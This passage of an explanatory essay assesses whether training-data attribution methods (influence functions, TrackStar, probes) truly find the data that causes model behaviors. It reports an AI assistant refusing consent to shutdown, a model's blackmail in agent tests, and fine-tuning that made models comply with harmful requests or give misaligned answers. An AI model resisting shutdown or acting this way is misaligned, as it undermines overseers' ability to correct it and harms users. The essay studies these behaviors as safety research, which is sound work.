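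The essay also objects that Anthropic's explanation seems to shift responsibility to novelists and critics of AI companies. Anthropic didn't ask anyone to stop writing, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a few more stories would matter among all the text models learn from. Even if stories about evil AI did cause the blackmail, the writers had no say in how Anthropic used them. The company chose its training data and could filter it, add better examples or train Claude more thoroughly for work as an agent.

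## Whether attribution scores find the data that caused a behavior

Influence scores gave early support to the suspicion that science fiction teaches AI models to resist shutdown. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues calculated which pretraining passages most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to shutdown and wrote that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the top passages had themes such as the will to survive and AIs with humanlike emotions. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passage shared the words "continue existing" with the answer but was otherwise irrelevant.

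Other queries showed the same change with scale. For an answer to a math word problem, the smaller model's most influential passage shared little with the answer except the word "clip", while the larger model's explained the reasoning for a similar problem, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. The researchers also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that had influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the small model but considerable influence in the large one. Larger models thus seem to learn more from a text's meaning and less from its exact words.

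But a list of fitting passages doesn't validate the method that produced it, because a good search engine given the shutdown answer would also return stories about AIs that want to live. An odd list doesn't discredit a method either, since a small model may have learned to write "continue existing" from an unrelated page that contains the phrase. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores numerically and found that EK-FAC predicted the effect of slightly reweighting a passage better than plain gradient similarity did, including in the 810-million-parameter model. That check covered only small changes to a finished model. Nobody pretrained the largest model again without the top passages to see whether the assistant would then agree to be shut down.

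### Tests on facts

Attribution scores are easier to test on facts because anyone can check whether a document states a fact. Chang and colleagues took 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and searched every passage that their 8-billion-parameter model was trained on. They compared TrackStar with BM25 text search and with Gecko, a model that finds texts with similar meanings.

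The researchers graded each method's top ten passages in two ways. They used another model to judge whether any of the ten stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
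| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Text search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

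But the second measure favors TrackStar. A gradient-based score like TrackStar's roughly estimates what one small training step on a passage would do, and the test consists of taking that step. The test also starts from the finished model. If the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, training it on one more sentence stating this will hardly change it, even if it learned the fact from such sentences. The test therefore shows which passages would change the finished model further, and these may not be the ones it originally learned from.

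Many of TrackStar's top passages contained only part of the fact. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city because the name is Ethiopian. About 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer, and such passages could make the model more likely to give that answer to any question. Other top passages were unrelated to the fact. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

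Attribution methods can also do much worse when they have more text to search. Chang and colleagues scored their version of TRAK on a scale where 1 means that a supporting sentence always comes first. It scored 0.401 when searching about 300 sentences per fact, and 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million. They attribute most of the failure to design choices that TrackStar makes differently. Still, success in a small pool, such as the 72 Wikipedia sections in the animal-welfare study, is weak evidence of how a method would do on a whole corpus.

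*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems. A document containing the answer appeared among the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the math problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

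The factual figures aren't quite success rates, because the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data and may not have included one with the answer. The larger model's questions were also more obscure, including one about the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

A document that influenced a model's answer to one problem about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to other slope problems with different numbers, whereas most factual questions had few influential documents in common. Explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that models learn procedures from many documents rather than looking up stored solutions. They think it unlikely that the models instead relied on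 rare documents missing from the sample. For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, the sample contained answers to individual steps, but the documents with those answers ranked below the top 500.

A habit such as presenting both sides of an issue seems more like a procedure than a fact. If so, many documents probably each contribute a little to it, and the document that most resembles a given answer may not matter much. This is an extrapolation, since the study tested only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations.

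### Removing a property and looking for it again

In these tests, nobody had shown which documents taught the model what it knew. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that begins by establishing this:

1. They chose a narrow property, such as a point of grammar, and separated every training sentence that had it from the rest of the corpus.
2. They trained one model on everything and another without those sentences, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
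3. They ranked the training sentences by their influence on the first model's answers and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The models had GPT-2's design and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, the researchers tested whether a model preferred a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. For facts, the model had to rank the right answer first out of as many as 60, in each of three wordings. The facts came from a corpus of openly licensed text and a corpus of Wikipedia text.

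| Property | Example | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Top ten with the property, best influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% |
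| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, open corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind of fact | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 perfectly identified sentences with reflexive pronouns, probably because a search for "himself" returns sentences containing "himself". BM25 matched the best influence method on word order and did worse on everything else.

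The ranking put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, though. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction cancels everything but the country, so BM25 can't rank a sentence that mentions both Paris and France above one that mentions only France. When they ranked sentences by their score for the right answer alone, BM25 did much better.

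For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, the influence methods needed the subtraction, because scores for the correct sentence alone weren't enough to find the right data. Someone tracing a chatbot's political opinion could write similar pairs, such as a sentence praising a politician and the same sentence with the praise changed to criticism. But most people who look up the sources of an answer don't have a second answer to compare it with.

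The results for facts also show how hard it is to isolate a cause. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned either half. Yet the model lost only 52 facts from the open corpus and 261 from Wikipedia. It also gained some facts. For example, with Warsaw gone from the training data, the model could stop confusing it with Prague and correctly name the capital of the Czech Republic.

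For the Wikipedia model, 19% of the top ten sentences chosen by K-FAC mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned only one. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers blame scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

These were small models, each trained once, and the scores covered a sample of about 5 million sentences. Larger models may behave differently, since Grosse and colleagues saw changes with scale. But the properties were chosen to be easy to trace, and a chatbot's politics would presumably be harder to trace.

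### Whether the unexpected documents matter

Sindlinger and colleagues' score counts any sentence without the property as a miss, even though some of these sentences may have helped the model. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could still teach a model to match a pronoun to "boy".

Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested this by retraining models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They studied 15 points of grammar in five small models trained on Wikipedia. For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the construction and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained new models without these sentences, and others without random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

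Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more in all 15 cases and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. Removing the sentences selected for one feature of grammar lowered accuracy on that feature by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on another by only 0.3.

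This is strong evidence that influence scores can find pretraining data that affects a behavior without resembling it. It also suggests that some of the apparent misses in Sindlinger and colleagues' test were real influences. But the largest losses were generally on grammar that the models had barely learned to begin with, and the models had only about 67 million parameters. The result also comes from removing about 60,000 sentences together, so it doesn't show that the first sentence on the list had a noticeable effect.

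The comparison with BM25 is the most important part for popular explanations, because people usually look for the source of an opinion by searching for text that expresses it. In this experiment, the text that most resembled the test questions mattered less than text chosen by its estimated influence.

### Disagreement between methods

If several methods estimated the same effect well, their rankings would agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, outside models that compare meanings, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately, while those that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task.

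The attribution methods agreed more on which of two examples matters more than on the ranking of a whole dataset. Schoenegger and Roth suggest this explains why quite different methods often do equally well in practical tests. But agreement doesn't prove that an example caused a behavior. In the cases Schoenegger and Roth examined closely, methods sometimes agreed because of shared words or features of the prompt format.

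Even gradient-based methods can differ from one another. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared standard influence functions with their own variant and found correlations between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of four datasets. Sindlinger and colleagues found that two ways of saving computation in the same method could produce rankings with a correlation as low as 0.20. The share of correct sentences in the top ten changed by at most 6 percentage points, so the rankings differed mostly elsewhere. This check used only 16 sentence pairs per point of grammar.

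Scores also depend on the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned models from several companies on the same examples of harmful advice. When they fine-tuned one model repeatedly with different random choices, the influence scores from those runs correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. A ranking made on an open model is therefore a poor guide to which examples mattered most in ChatGPT or Claude.

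A ranking can also do no better than chance when researchers use it to choose which examples to delete. In the refusal experiment by Luo and colleagues, deleting the highest-scoring examples weakened refusal slightly less than deleting random ones.

### Cases in which researchers found the cause

The clearest success with real training data comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), which studied a change in behavior that nobody had deliberately introduced. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. Afterward, it often complied if the request also included an instruction about length or format, though it still refused without one.

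The researchers collected 150 requests on which the two versions of the model behaved differently. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the harmful answer and the refusal, and averaged the results into a probe. They then measured the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the probe. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the training had rewarded the harmful answer.

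Retraining confirmed that these pairs contributed to the harmful behavior. Removing the top 30,000, about 8% of the data, cut the behavior by 63% on requests that the researchers hadn't used to build the probe. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%, though part of that reduction came from teaching the model to refuse, not just from removing what the pairs had originally taught. Removing the pairs didn't noticeably lower the model's math and instruction-following scores.

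When the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, a gradient-based method and a language-model judge both did better than the probe. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, and running it cost about $30 in computing time, compared with about $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge.

Goodfire also identified a source of the behavior. Twenty language models had written the answers in the preference data, and retraining without the answers from the four most problematic models reduced the behavior by 84%. Popular explanations are supposed to provide this kind of finding, with a specific source and a measured effect. But an outsider would have had little reason to suspect those four models.

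Kowal and colleagues tested attribution on harmful data that researchers had planted. Standard influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to the exact words of an answer, so they can pick up topics unrelated to the behavior. For one model's violent answer to a question about revenge, they ranked groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food among the most influential. Concept Influence instead estimates how much each example contributes to a trait, such as being evil, using a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the trait. For the same answer, it ranked examples about criminality and conspiracy theories highest.

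The team fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmful and half harmless examples. In every test, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model substantially less evil, according to a language-model judge. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model much more evil than training on the whole dataset, so the scores also reflected differences among the harmful examples.

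A simpler method, which measures only how strongly an example activates the trait's direction, was about 20 times faster. It did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on math problems with planted mistakes. A math problem with a mistake doesn't look evil, so a method that ignores how training on it changes the model can easily miss its effect.

The team also tried a real-world collection of conversations, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the simpler method rated safest raised it to 0.8 and taught the model to follow instructions equally well. This result is useful to developers, but the harm was small to start with, and some of the improvement may come from using less data.

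Paulo and colleagues ran a harder test in which every example was harmful. After OLMo 3 7B was trained on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The team trained 12 models for each condition, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

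The attribution scores captured information that a reader might miss. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these features worked less well than choosing them by influence score. The researchers still don't know why some bad advice is more influential than other bad advice.

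### When to trust a score

Attribution has worked best on narrow behaviors. Xiao and Aranguri could compare a harmful answer with a refusal to the same request, and the grammar studies could compare two nearly identical sentences. It's harder to write such a pair for a general liberal lean or a sympathetic manner. Rosser and Lee's attempts to filter out broad habits mostly failed.

The responsible data also has to be concentrated enough for a ranking to separate it from the rest. In Kowal and colleagues' mixtures, only half of the examples were harmful. In Paulo and colleagues' test, all of the examples were harmful, and removing a fifth of them could lower misalignment by only about 5 points, because the remaining examples taught much the same thing. A small effect in a case like this means that no small part of the data was responsible, not that the ranking is wrong.

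Attribution scores are easier to trust for post-training than for pretraining. A preference dataset is small enough to score in full and to retrain on. The model is also already close to its final state when it trains on this data, which suits methods that calculate small changes to a finished model. For pretraining, Dai and colleagues provide good evidence from retraining, but only in tiny models. Nobody has retrained the models with 8, 35 and 52 billion parameters without the highest-ranked documents.

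Even when a behavior and its data seem suitable for attribution, researchers need to confirm the scores by retraining the model several times without the high-scoring examples and comparing the results with those from removing random examples. Ideally, they would also retrain without the examples found by a text search, since a simple search might have identified the cause just as well.

The passages that Grosse and colleagues found for the shutdown answer meet few of these conditions. The behavior was narrow, but the suspected text was spread through pretraining, and no one tested the effect of removing it. Explanations of political slant are weaker still, because neither the behavior nor the data is narrow. In both cases, attribution scores can reasonably be used to choose which groups of text to remove in an experiment, but without that experiment they are poor evidence that a source caused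 the behavior.

Data with low attribution scores can still cause a behavior. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on only the least influential 5% of the bad advice, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% before training. Those examples had scored low because the rest of the dataset trained the same behavior more strongly.
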